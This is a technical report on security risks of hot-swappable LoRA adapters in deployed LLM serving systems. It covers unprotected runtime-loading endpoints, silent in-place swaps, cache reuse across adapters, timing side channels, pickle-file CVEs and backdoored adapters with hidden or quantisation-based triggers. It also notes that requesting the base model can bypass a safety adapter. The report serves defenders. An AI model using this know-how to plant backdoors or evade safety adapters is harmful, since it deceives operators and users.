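# Security risks of hot-swappable adapters in deployed language model systems

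## How adapters work and how servers switch between them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. An adapter is a small, separately stored set of weights that modifies the behaviour of a model, called the base model, without changing the base model's own weights. Because adapters are small, a company can keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each request, which engineers call multi-adapter serving. Loading, unloading or replacing an adapter while the server keeps running is called a hot swap.

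Sharing one base model among many adapters saves a great deal of memory. It also makes the behaviour of a deployed system depend on files that people can change separately from the base model. Those files often come from strangers through hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face for sharing models and adapters. An operator may have examined its base model closely and still deploy a system whose behaviour nobody in the organisation trained or tested. How an attacker could exploit this depends on what an adapter does to the base model's weights and how a server uses the name in a request to find and apply an adapter's weights.

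### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers can fine-tune a base model to do one job better, such as writing database queries, by training it further on examples of that job. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each new job produces another full-sized model. One copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes 350 GB, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would take about 35 TB.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, the method that most adapters now use. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying an input vector x by a weight matrix W. Fine-tuning adds a change to W. Hu, Shen and colleagues hypothesized that this change has a simple structure, so that the product of two thin matrices, B and A, can represent it. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank, usually between 4 and 128. Training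 adjusts only A and B and leaves W unchanged. B starts out as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until it is trained.

The adapted layer computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

Both sides give the same result. On the left, the server adds the adapter into the weights and then multiplies once, while on the right it runs the base model's weights unchanged and adds a correction afterwards. In practice, a constant also multiplies BA and sets how strongly the adapter acts.

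A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers for each of A and B, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that, for any layer, the adapter's size is the rank times the sum of the input and output dimensions, while the full matrix's size is the product of those dimensions. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, which reduced the file for each task to about 35 MB. Storing a hundred tasks then took roughly 354 GB, nearly all of it for the shared base model.

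The small percentage describes an adapter's storage size and is a poor guide to how much the adapter can change the model. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change all 16.8 million entries of W, although only in patterns that a low rank allows.

Adapters are not always small. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and an adapter may carry separate matrices for each. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives calculated sizes for adapters at rank 64. An adapter for Llama 3 8B, a conventional model, takes 0.21 GB, compared with 16 GB for the base weights. An adapter for Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has 128 experts, takes 6.18 GB, compared with 60 GB for the base weights. A hundred gigabytes of GPU memory can hold 474 of the Llama adapters but only 16 of the Qwen ones, so a server with a large collection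 has to keep moving adapters in and out.

### Merged, selected and composed adapters

People use the word "merging" for several different things, and the differences matter for security.

Strictly, merging means computing W + BA once and keeping the result as the new weights. Hu and colleagues recommended this for deployment because the merged model runs at the same speed as the original. The adapter then affects every request, whether or not it is wanted. The merged file has the same shape as the base model's file, and nothing in it marks what the adapter changed. Recovering BA requires subtracting the original base weights, so someone with only the merged file cannot do it.

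To select an adapter for each request, the server uses the right-hand side of the formula and keeps W unchanged. A request that names adapter 1 gets Wx + B₁A₁x, while one that names adapter 2 gets Wx + B₂A₂x. A malicious adapter therefore changes only the outputs of requests that name it, provided that the server matches requests to adapters correctly.

Composition applies two or more adapters to the same request by computing Wx + w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x, where the w's set how much each adapter contributes. The serving program LoRAX supports this directly. Predibase's documentation page *Merging Adapters* shows a request that combines several adapters with weights of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.7, and calls this merging even though the combination applies only to that request. vLLM, another widely used serving program, allows only one adapter per prompt, according to its *LoRA Adapters* page.

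A system that combines adapters may also choose the mixture automatically. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that picks the most relevant adapters for each input and adds up their outputs, changing only the scaling factors so that no weights need reloading. A system can instead merge the adapters' weight changes into one and attach that single change. At a single layer, with the same fixed proportions, the two methods give identical results. With either method, a user may receive a response from a mixture that no person selected or tested.

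Some composition methods also do something that their names hide. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) gives formulas for several methods in PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library. The concatenation method yields exactly the weighted sum above. The "linear" method, as the formulas have it, adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together, and multiplies afterwards. With all weights set to one, two adapters then produce

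(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms multiply one adapter's B by the other's A, and neither publisher trained these combinations. Even without such cross-terms, a language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so combining two adapters does not simply add their behaviours together. Testing each adapter alone therefore gives limited assurance about the pair.

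Large deployments mix these arrangements. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, analysed a week of traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company with over a thousand adapters in production. For one base model, the top five adapters received more than 70% of requests. Those five get enough traffic to justify merged copies on dedicated machines, but each of the others gets well under 1% of requests and has to share a machine.

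### The path of a request

A request to a multi-adapter server carries a prompt and the name of an adapter. In vLLM, the name goes in the "model" field, which otherwise holds the name of a complete model, so an adapter called "sql-lora" looks to the caller like any other model. Internally, vLLM maps each name to a numerical identifier and a path to the adapter's files. SGLang, another serving program, accepts the form base-model:adapter-name in the same field.

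The way servers switch between adapters owes much to a few research systems from 2023 and 2024. All of them rely on a GPU's ability to generate text for many requests at once in little more time than one takes. *Punica* (Chen, Ye et al., 2023) reports that a generation step took 11 milliseconds for a single short request and 13 for a batch of 32. Batching normally requires every request to use the same model. Punica avoids this restriction by computing Wx for the whole batch together, then adding each request's own BAx with a custom GPU routine.

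Punica's scheduler sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, which already holds the base model. If the adapter is missing, the server copies its A and B matrices from main memory while the GPU carries on with other requests. The copy takes about 2 milliseconds and a generation step takes around 30 milliseconds, so the adapter is in place by the time the next step starts, and the new request joins the batch. Hot swapping appeals to operators because nothing has to restart, but this also means that an unauthorised swap need not cause an interruption that would draw attention.

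*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for serving many adapters. It keeps them all in main memory, copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs, and fetches adapters early for requests in the queue. On the GPU, adapter weights share a pool of memory with the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it from the start. The pool is divided into small pages, with pages of adapter weights interleaved among pages of users' cached data. On one 80 GB GPU, throughput fell only from 8.05 to 7.61 requests per second as the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. Sheng and colleagues also tried merging each adapter into the base model in turn, which was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two because switching left the GPU idle.

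Computing the correction term takes longer than its small number of weights suggests. *dLoRA* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it takes 38.9% as long as the base computation. The dLoRA system therefore switches between two modes. When requests for different adapters arrive together, it computes the corrections separately, and when one adapter dominates, it merges that adapter into the base weights in memory and later removes it. It also copies adapters between replicas, which are machines running the same base model. Because of merging, the weights in memory sometimes differ from the published base weights, so a defender checking them has to account for the mode. Since an adapter may be on several machines at once, withdrawing a bad one requires finding every copy.

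Current systems add layers of naming and storage to these designs. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a service that trains and serves adapters, using vLLM to generate text. A user-facing name points to a record, which points to a revision (a frozen snapshot of one adapter), which maps to an identifier valid only inside one serving process. If the adapter's weights are not already in a GPU slot, the server checks a cache in ordinary memory, then fetches the file from shared storage if the cache doesn't have it. Mind Lab built a catalogue of a million adapter revisions, but held only 369 in one server's cache during a test and ran at most 64 different ones in the same batch. Most adapters that a request can name are therefore files on disk that the server has yet to read.

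Before admitting an adapter, MinT checks that the adapter's base model family, the layers it modifies, its rank and its file layout match the running server. These checks ensure that the adapter will run, but they do not test whether it behaves as its publisher claims.

Other 2026 designs move adapters further from the base model. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen et al., 2026) puts them on a dedicated server. During generation, the machines running the base model send intermediate results to this server over the network, and it returns the corrections. *PLoRA* (2026) keeps collections of a thousand or more adapters in a pool of memory outside the GPU. Whoever controls the separate server or pool can change outputs without accessing the machine that holds the base model.

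Hot swapping in the narrow sense means replacing one adapter with another under the same name, and it is a documented feature of common software. Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters* describes a PEFT function that overwrites the loaded weights in place and keeps the adapter's name. vLLM has a similar option meant for reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions of an adapter while it is in use. A client that sends the same name before and after the swap gets different weights, and nothing in the request indicates the change. MinT's frozen revisions partly address this because the operator can record which revision produced a given answer.

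### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or some feature of the deployment. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) states that the attacker wants a poisoned adapter file to have the same structure as a clean one, do its advertised task just as well, and misbehave when the trigger is present. Ordinary testing is weak against this because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it.

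Triggers in the deployment itself are even harder to anticipate. Operators often quantise a base model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that behaves well on the full-precision base but misbehaves once the base is quantised. A content-moderation adapter of this kind might then label unsafe material as safe. The user types nothing unusual, and a reviewer who tested the adapter at full precision would have seen nothing wrong.

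Researchers usually measure such attacks by attack success rate, the share of test inputs meant to activate the attack that produce the attacker's intended result. If an experimenter puts the trigger into 200 prompts and gets the malicious output on 180, the rate is 90%. Researchers also need to measure how often the malicious behaviour appears on prompts without the trigger, because an adapter that misbehaves on every prompt would score 100% but be easy to detect. Both rates are measured with the adapter already loaded, and neither measures how often victims load such an adapter or how often the trigger occurs in practice.

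### Who controls what, and where an attack can enter

Five parties have a hand in a typical deployment, though one organisation may play several of the roles.

| Party | What it controls | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, who trains and uploads the adapter | Training data, training method, the description on the hub | How operators will deploy the adapter, and with what else |
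| Hub | Accounts, stored files, downloads, any scanning | The publisher's account of how training went |
| Operator, who runs the base model and the server | Which adapters load, under which names, and who may change them | The behaviour of adapters from outside |
| Tenant, a customer sharing the server | Its own application and its choice among available adapters | That the server applies the right adapter and keeps tenants apart |
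| End user | The text of a request | Nearly everything else, including which adapter answered |

The attacks that matter for hot-swappable adapters require influence over an adapter or the system that selects and applies it. They can work even when the base model is sound.

In the threat model of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a malicious publisher can poison an adapter's training examples, alter the training method and run any test on it before releasing it. The person who downloads the adapter file has all the weights but cannot independently verify the data, the training or even the authorship. Hidden behaviour is also difficult to find by inspecting the weights directly, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

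An attacker can reach many users by distributing an adapter through a hub. Major base models mostly come from established organisations, but individual developers publish most adapters, and the survey found no institutional review between upload and use. The attacker also does not have to build a following from nothing. In the *Causal-Guided Detoxify* attack, the attacker downloads someone else's adapter and turns it into a backdoored version that does the same job, which users may pick for the same reasons they would pick the original.

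Anyone who can call the load operation can add an adapter directly to a running system, without compromising a publisher or a hub. This is why vLLM's documentation warns against enabling runtime loading in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

The server maps each adapter's name to its weights, so an attacker who can write to the adapter's folder, or edit the record that points to it, can alter the answers without changing any request or application. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) assumes such an attacker, who controls the host machine, its storage and its network and can replace files after someone has approved them. A digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes, can identify the approved adapter. Li and colleagues point out that the digest must also match what the server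 reads at run time, and that the loaded adapter must contribute to the output. A wrong scaling setting can cancel the effect of an adapter whose weights are intact.

The option to run the base model without an adapter matters most for a safety adapter, which supplies refusals, content moderation or another protective function. vLLM lists the base model beside its adapters among the models a request can name. If the refusals come from an adapter and callers may choose freely, a caller can avoid them by requesting the base model.

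Attackers can also exploit systems that combine adapters, because harmful behaviour may appear only when certain adapters are used together. An attacker could publish two adapters that each pass inspection, or one designed to interact with someone else's popular adapter. The attack takes effect when an operator or an automatic selector combines the adapters.

Sharing memory between tenants also creates risks. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cloud serving, lists leakage of prompts between tenants and snooping through side channels (indirect signals such as timing) among the risks of sharing memory and caches. These risks apply to shared serving in general, but adapters add to the traffic in that memory, and performance studies show that one tenant's adapters can affect another's service. When Jaiswal and colleagues ran a rank-8 adapter beside a rank-128 one,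 the time within which 95% of the smaller adapter's requests got their first token rose by 84%. In *MinT*'s tests, loading new adapters without admission control pushed the same measure above 20 seconds for tenants whose own adapters were already loaded. Neither study involved an attack, but a tenant might try to use these effects to slow down its neighbours.

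## What serving software allows, according to its documentation and vulnerability records

Whether someone can add or replace an adapter on a running server depends mostly on how the operator has configured the serving software. vLLM's settings also affect operators who use it through AIBrix or NVIDIA's Dynamo, two systems for running models on many machines.

### Loading adapters into a running vLLM server

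A vLLM server receives each kind of request at its own address, called an endpoint. Requests to /v1/load_lora_adapter and /v1/unload_lora_adapter add and remove adapters while the server runs. A load request contains a name for the adapter and the path to its files. Once the adapter is loaded, anyone who can send prompts can select it by name.

Both endpoints are off by default. To turn them on, an operator has to start the server with --enable-lora and set VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to True. vLLM's *Security* page warns that dynamic loading is "not a secure operation" and advises against it wherever untrusted clients can reach the server. Operators who need dynamic loading should put a reverse proxy, which filters incoming requests, in front of the server so that only trusted administrators can reach the endpoints.

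vLLM can also require an API key, a secret string that clients send with each request. The key protects the load and unload endpoints, but the same key also gives access to chat, and vLLM's documentation describes no separate permission for administrators. If runtime loading is on and nothing filters requests, a customer with a key for chat could load an adapter or unload someone else's.

The key also leaves some endpoints open, including /invocations, which accepts prompts, and /update_weights, which can change the model's own weights. A proxy that blocked only the two adapter endpoints would therefore leave another way to change the model's behaviour. vLLM's developers recommend that the proxy allow only a short list of endpoints.

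vLLM can also load an adapter without anyone calling the load endpoint. An operator can install a resolver, a plugin that looks for an adapter whenever a request names one that the server has not yet loaded. vLLM comes with one resolver for a local folder and another for Hugging Face, and both need the same runtime-loading setting. With the first, a request for "foobar" causes the server to look for a folder of that name and try to load its contents. With the second, the server downloads the adapter from Hugging Face, choosing from a list of repositories that the operator has set.

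With a resolver in place, anyone who can send a prompt can also load an adapter from the chosen folder or repositories. The owners of those repositories still control the files in them. vLLM's documentation describes remote downloads as insecure and not intended for production. Because /invocations needs no key, a resolver might let a caller without credentials load an adapter, although vLLM's developers do not discuss that combination.

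Someone with permission to load adapters may also be able to disable one without altering its files. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models come in two layouts, and when a server accepts both, the caller declares which one a file uses. vLLM does not check this declaration. If it is wrong, the server puts the weights in the wrong places and the model produces garbage. No error message appears, and the file's digest still matches.

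The content of a request can also determine whether an adapter applies. An operator can register one adapter for audio and another for images, and vLLM applies the matching one automatically. Since vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, a request that contains both audio and images gets neither.

### Who may choose an adapter's source in Dynamo and AIBrix

To load an adapter in Dynamo, a caller sends a name and a source address to the /v1/loras endpoint. The source can be a local file, a folder in cloud storage or a Hugging Face repository. In the examples in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* guide for Dynamo, this endpoint is on port 8081 and prompts go to port 8000. Using separate ports makes it easier to let customers send prompts while allowing only administrators to load adapters. However, the guide mentions no key or permission for the load endpoint. The server also fetches files from cloud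 storage with its own credentials, so a caller might be able to load a private adapter that they could not download themselves.

NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice also covers requests that should use an adapter but get an answer from the base model. The advice is to check that the adapter's name is spelled correctly and that the machine handling the request has loaded it. If the base model's answers look plausible, people may not notice that the adapter was not used.

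Operators can instead describe each adapter in a configuration record in Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on many machines. Dynamo then loads the adapter on every machine that runs the matching base model. Anyone allowed to create these records can choose an adapter's source, so the operator has to control access to the records through Kubernetes.

AIBrix works in a similar way. A user creates a record with the adapter's name, base model and source, and AIBrix has the vLLM servers load the adapter. According to AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* page, this requires the setting that vLLM's developers warn about. The page describes the arrangement as ready for production and does not repeat the warning.

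The two sets of advice do not necessarily conflict, because vLLM's advice includes an exception for an isolated, fully trusted environment. AIBrix's sample configuration gives the vLLM server an address that works only inside the cluster, and outside requests arrive through a gateway. But the sample sets no API key, so any other program in the cluster that can reach vLLM could load adapters. A second AIBrix example sets a key, but users send the same key with their prompts that AIBrix uses to load adapters. Those users could also load adapters if the gateway passes such requests on to vLLM.

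None of this software has a documented way to give different customers permission to use different adapters. Li and colleagues, whose system protects a service with one fixed adapter, leave this to future work. They suggest the authorisation for each request should include the adapter's identity, what the client may use and the conditions the adapter's owner has set.

### Replacing an adapter under the same name

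Suppose an insurer uses a vLLM server to run an adapter named "claims", which sorts insurance claims into routine and suspicious ones and is stored in a folder called v1. The server then receives a request to load "claims" from a folder called v2, with load_inplace set to true. vLLM replaces the old weights and keeps the name. An intruder with the API key would send the same request as an engineer installing an improvement.

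The insurer's applications continue to request "claims" and receive answers in the usual form. The server's list of models shows each adapter's name, base model and file location. The name and base model stay the same. The location should change from v1 to v2, but it would also stay the same if an intruder overwrote the files in v1 and then reloaded that folder.

AIBrix's sample log entries record the adapter's name, the machine that loaded it and the address its files came from. Similar entries in the operator's logs would show that a load took place at noon, but not whether the files at that address had changed, because the entries contain no digest. If everyone uses one key, the key does not identify the sender either. To investigate later, the insurer would need a record of the caller, the time and the files' digest for every load. If it also stored the digest with each answer, it could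 tell which claims the new version had sorted.

The insurer also has to discard the intermediate results that v1 left in the server's KV cache. The server can use prefix caching to reuse these results when a later prompt begins with the same text, which saves time when many prompts share a long opening, such as the insurer's instructions for sorting claims. But the results depend on the adapter as well as the text. If the server reuses results from before noon, v2 will generate its answer from results that v1 computed.

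vLLM saves results in blocks and gives each block a label, which it later uses to find matching text. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that this label includes an internal adapter number, which keeps different adapters' results apart. vLLM's documentation does not state whether an in-place replacement changes that number, so a careful operator would assume that the old results remain. The endpoint for clearing the prefix cache works only in a development mode that vLLM's developers warn against using in production.

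Many large deployments add a second cache that several servers share. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined three programs that connect vLLM to a shared cache. All three label cached results with the text and some basic facts about the model, but not the adapter. Two adapters can therefore receive each other's results even if their names differ.

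SGLang 0.5.20 separates adapters' cached results using an identifier based on each adapter's name and the location of its files. In Song and colleagues' tests, this worked for two differently named adapters but failed when they replaced an adapter's weights in place. SGLang then reused the old adapter's results for all 5,376 tokens (words or parts of words) of the shared opening, and the new adapter's output differed from its output without the cache.

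To measure the harm such mixing can do, Song and colleagues used one adapter that labelled reviews as positive or negative in the usual way and another that reversed the labels. On 100 short reviews, the second adapter's accuracy fell from 94% to 64% when it received the first adapter's results. In another experiment, they varied the share of each prompt's results that came from the other adapter. Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when that share was a quarter (33 tokens), and larger shares did not lower it further. Removing only some of the other adapter's results may therefore achieve little.

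The effect is unusually easy to see when two adapters have opposite aims, and most updates change much less. *CacheReforge* (2026) measured a series of small updates to an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B. After 32 updates, the score on a controlled task rose from 53.84% to 58.79% when the server recomputed everything, but only to 54.75% when it reused old results, which erased about four-fifths of the improvement. For updates to some parts of the model, reusing old results made almost no difference.

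Neither study tested a backdoored adapter, but their results suggest that an insurer who replaced a malicious adapter with a clean one could still serve answers that the malicious one had influenced. To prevent this, the insurer would have to deal with four kinds of stored material.

| Stored material | Why it matters after the replacement | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache on each server | It may contain v1's intermediate results | Restart the server, or load v2 under a new name |
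| Cache shared between servers | It may contain v1's results even after a restart | Delete the entries, or start a new section of the cache |
| Downloaded adapter files | A later reload could bring back v1 | Delete local copies and check the digest of the new files |
| Finished answers saved for reuse | v1 wrote them | Delete them |

Some requests may also be in progress at noon. vLLM's in-place option is meant to avoid interrupting them, so an answer that began under v1 could finish under v2. To prevent this, an operator can stop accepting new requests, let current ones finish, and then make the change.

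Song and colleagues also developed a fix. The SGLang version computes a digest of the adapter's contents and includes it in the label. This took about one second for a 40 MB adapter on the first load and prevented the reuse of old results in the replacement test. The vLLM version identifies the adapter by name instead. It would distinguish "claims" from other adapters but, on that description, not v2 from v1. Operators can avoid the problem by never reusing a name, provided the cache labels include the name.

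### Keeping tenants' cached prompts apart

Separating cached results by adapter keeps answers correct, but it doesn't protect tenants who use the same adapter from each other. The server returns the first token sooner when the start of a prompt is already cached. A tenant can therefore submit guesses, time the replies and work out whether another tenant recently sent the same text.

In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested vLLM on an A100 GPU with a 2,119-token prompt opening. The first token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds when the opening was new and after 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a template with only one unknown field. An attacker who knows the template could use a single request to check whether someone had asked about a particular account number.

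An operator can prevent this by having vLLM add a secret value, called a salt, to each tenant's cache labels. Identical text from two tenants then gets different labels, so neither tenant can reuse the other's results. The salt is off by default, and Song and colleagues found that the three programs connecting vLLM to shared caches did not apply it. An attacker using one server could therefore detect a prompt that a victim had sent to another. Given 100 candidate prompts, the attacker picked the right one 93% of the time. SGLang 0.5.20 prevented tenants with different salts from reusing each other's results, but the older version 0.5.8.post1 did not.

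Such attacks become less reliable on a busy server. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) timed pairs of requests, one with a cached prompt and one with an uncached prompt, on a vLLM server that was also handling real users' traffic. The cached prompt was faster in 79% of pairs, but in only 63% when two programs added a steady stream of extra requests, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

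An attacker can partly compensate by repeating the test. If each attempt were independent and right 63% of the time, the majority result from nine attempts would be right about 80% of the time. Heavy traffic therefore makes the attack slower and less certain but doesn't prevent it. Load is one of several factors. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that longer shared openings and larger models make the timing difference easier to detect, while faster GPUs shrink it.

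Operators have a reason to keep sharing, because full separation slows responses. The server has to process common instructions again for every tenant's first request. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that full separation raised the typical wait for the first token by roughly 45% on a model with 14 billion weights under moderate load.

These studies measured only what timing reveals about the text of prompts. Timing could plausibly also reveal which adapter another tenant uses. vLLM's own cache normally reuses results only for the same adapter, so a fast reply to a prompt sent with the "claims" adapter would suggest that someone had recently used that adapter with the same text. A server may also respond sooner when an adapter is already in GPU memory than when it has to fetch the files. The reliability of either signal is unknown.

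### Published vulnerabilities

The risks described so far mostly follow from how the software normally works. Vulnerability records instead cover mistakes in the code that developers have acknowledged and usually fixed. Many records have a CVE number, an identifier that databases share. Two kinds of mistake in vLLM are relevant to adapters.

The first is reading files unsafely. PyTorch, the software library that vLLM uses for its calculations, can save weights in the pickle format. A pickle file can contain code as well as numbers, and reading the file can run that code. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* notice refers to an intern at ByteDance who attacked training runs by planting code in saved models. Researchers have also found malicious files on public hubs.

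OSV's *GHSA-rh4j-5rhw-hr54* (2025), the original advisory for CVE-2025-24357, describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded downloaded models before version 0.7.0. vLLM did not turn on weights_only, a PyTorch option meant to block code hidden in model files, so an attacker could publish a malicious model and run commands on the machine of anyone who loaded it. Files in the newer safetensors format are not affected.

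vLLM 0.7.0 turned the option on, but OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), published three months later, explains that the option did not work safely in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. vLLM installed PyTorch 2.5.1 by default. vLLM 0.8.0 completed the fix with a newer version of PyTorch. NVD's *CVE-2025-24357 Detail* (2025), the US government's record, lists only 0.7.0 as the fixed version, so an operator who relied on that record could have upgraded only as far as a release that was still vulnerable.

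CVE-2025-24357 concerns the function that loads complete models. The advisories do not mention the adapter endpoints, so they do not establish that loading an adapter could run code in the same way. However, Rapid7's *CVE-2026-71281* describes a similar mistake, unsafe file reading, in Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT. It affects code that prepares new adapters by two methods, LoRA-GA and CorDA, so it probably matters more to people who train adapters than to servers that apply finished ones.

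The second kind of mistake makes a server slow. Programs often search text with patterns, and a badly chosen pattern can take a very long time on certain inputs. OSV's *GHSA-j828-28rj-hfhp* (2025) lists four such patterns in vLLM, one of them in its LoRA code. That pattern looks for an opening parenthesis and then a closing one at the end of the text. On a string of n opening parentheses with no closing one, the program starts a search at every parenthesis and scans the rest of the string each time. This takes about n²/2 steps, or about 50 million for a string of 10,000 parentheses.

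The advisory does not explain how an attacker's text would reach the LoRA pattern. The likely route is an adapter's configuration file, in which case the attacker would need a way to get the adapter loaded. The flaw cannot expose data or change answers. vLLM's developers fixed it in May 2025, but it did not receive a CVE number until June 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026). Until then, anyone who searched only for CVE numbers would have missed it.

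| Record | Problem | Affected vLLM versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-24357 | A malicious model file can run code | All before 0.7.0 | 0.7.0, incompletely | 7.5, high |
| GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw | The first fix fails with older PyTorch | All before 0.8.0 | 0.8.0 | 9.8, critical |
| CVE-2025-71379 | Crafted text can slow the server | 0.6.3 to just before 0.9.0 | 0.9.0 | 4.3, medium, in the original advisory |

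A third report concerns the load endpoint directly, but it is not an accepted vulnerability. It appears on huntr's *vllm-project / vllm* page, which lists reports submitted by researchers, with the status "not applicable". The report, dated March 2026, alleges that a caller could use path traversal, a specially written file path that reaches outside the intended folder, to learn whether a particular file exists on the server.

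That status is a reason not to count the report as a known flaw, but it does not prove the behaviour is harmless. A May 2024 report on the same list, about the function behind CVE-2025-24357, was also marked only "informative", and vLLM's developers published their advisory about that function eight months later.

These records do not show how many deployments are exposed. AIBrix's sample configuration specifies vLLM 0.7.1, a version affected by both the incomplete fix and the slow patterns, but the sample does not show how many operators copied it or later upgraded. A severity score measures how serious an attack could be and how difficult it is, not how many servers are vulnerable.

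The records also omit risks that come from documented features. If a customer loads an adapter with a shared API key, vLLM is working as designed, so there is no flaw to record as a CVE. The same applies to vLLM's cache folders. The developers warn that the server reads files in these folders without checking whether they have been altered, and that some can run code.

To estimate how many deployments are exposed, researchers would need to know how many servers have runtime loading turned on and who can reach their load endpoints. A scan of the public internet could find some of these servers, but it would miss those on private networks, where an employee or another tenant might be able to reach the endpoints.

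## Malicious adapters found on public hubs

Even if an operator lets only trusted staff load adapters, the files they download can be dangerous in two ways. A code payload is a hidden program that runs when someone opens the file and can steal passwords or give an attacker control of the machine. A behavioural payload, such as a backdoor, is in the weights, so the file opens safely but the model misbehaves.

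Security researchers have found malicious code in many repositories on Hugging Face, including one labelled as a LoRA adapter. Researchers have also built adapters in laboratories that make a model behave maliciously, but there seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker using one against real victims.

### What the safetensors format prevents

Loading a pickle file can run code, as in the vLLM flaw CVE-2025-24357, because the file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it reads them. Some instructions call a function, and the file supplies both the function's name and its inputs. An ordinary model file uses these calls to rebuild arrays of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands with the permissions of whoever opened the file.

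A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a header that gives each array's name, shape and number type. It has no executable instructions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists safetensors among the formats that prevent code execution by design.

Converting a backdoored pickle file to safetensors removes any code but keeps the backdoor, because a behavioural payload consists of numbers in the weights, which the conversion copies exactly. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, explain that the malicious logic in such a model is not text or functions that a code scanner could search for.

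### How many adapters hubs hold and what they scan for

Recent figures for adapters alone are rough. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, from May 2026, puts the number of LoRA adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands but gives no exact count. More precise figures are older and cover only part of Hugging Face. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) counted 1,909 adapters for Llama-2-7b on 8 May 2025, of which 1,836 were LoRAs. Across the four base models they checked, 4,311 of 4,543 adapters (95%) were LoRAs. A search of the site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results but probably missed many adapters without the word in their names.

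Hugging Face (2026) reported that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models during 2025, with users increasingly publishing their own adapters and fine-tuned models. In a later report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day in the first seven months of 2026. These include quantised and fully fine-tuned copies as well as adapters, so the number of Qwen adapters is smaller.

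Anyone with an account can upload an adapter, but few uploads reach many people. About half of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. An attacker would therefore need to make an adapter popular or get a particular organisation to choose it. Adapters, like full models, can become popular. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a single LoRA for an image generator can get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads on sites such as Civitai.

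Hugging Face automatically scans every file for malware each time someone changes the repository (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). For pickle files, the site also lists the functions that a file would import (Hugging Face, *Pickle Scanning*). Outside companies, including JFrog and Protect AI, add their own scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, Protect AI's product catches pickle, Keras and other exploits. VirusTotal (2025) added its results to the file pages in October 2025.

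These scanners look for malware and for code that exploits a file format. Their descriptions don't mention loading an adapter onto its base model and testing the model's answers. A backdoored adapter in safetensors format would probably pass, because the file contains no malicious code.

When a scanner finds unsafe code in a file, the site displays a warning, but people may still be able to download the file. A file without a warning has not necessarily passed, because its scan may be pending or may have failed.

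### The test-lora-weights repository

The clearest public case involving an adapter is a Hugging Face repository called test-lora-weights. Hala Ali, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, reported it to Hugging Face on 5 May 2026. It contained two files named like ordinary LoRA weights, lora_weights.bin and pytorch_lora_weights.bin.

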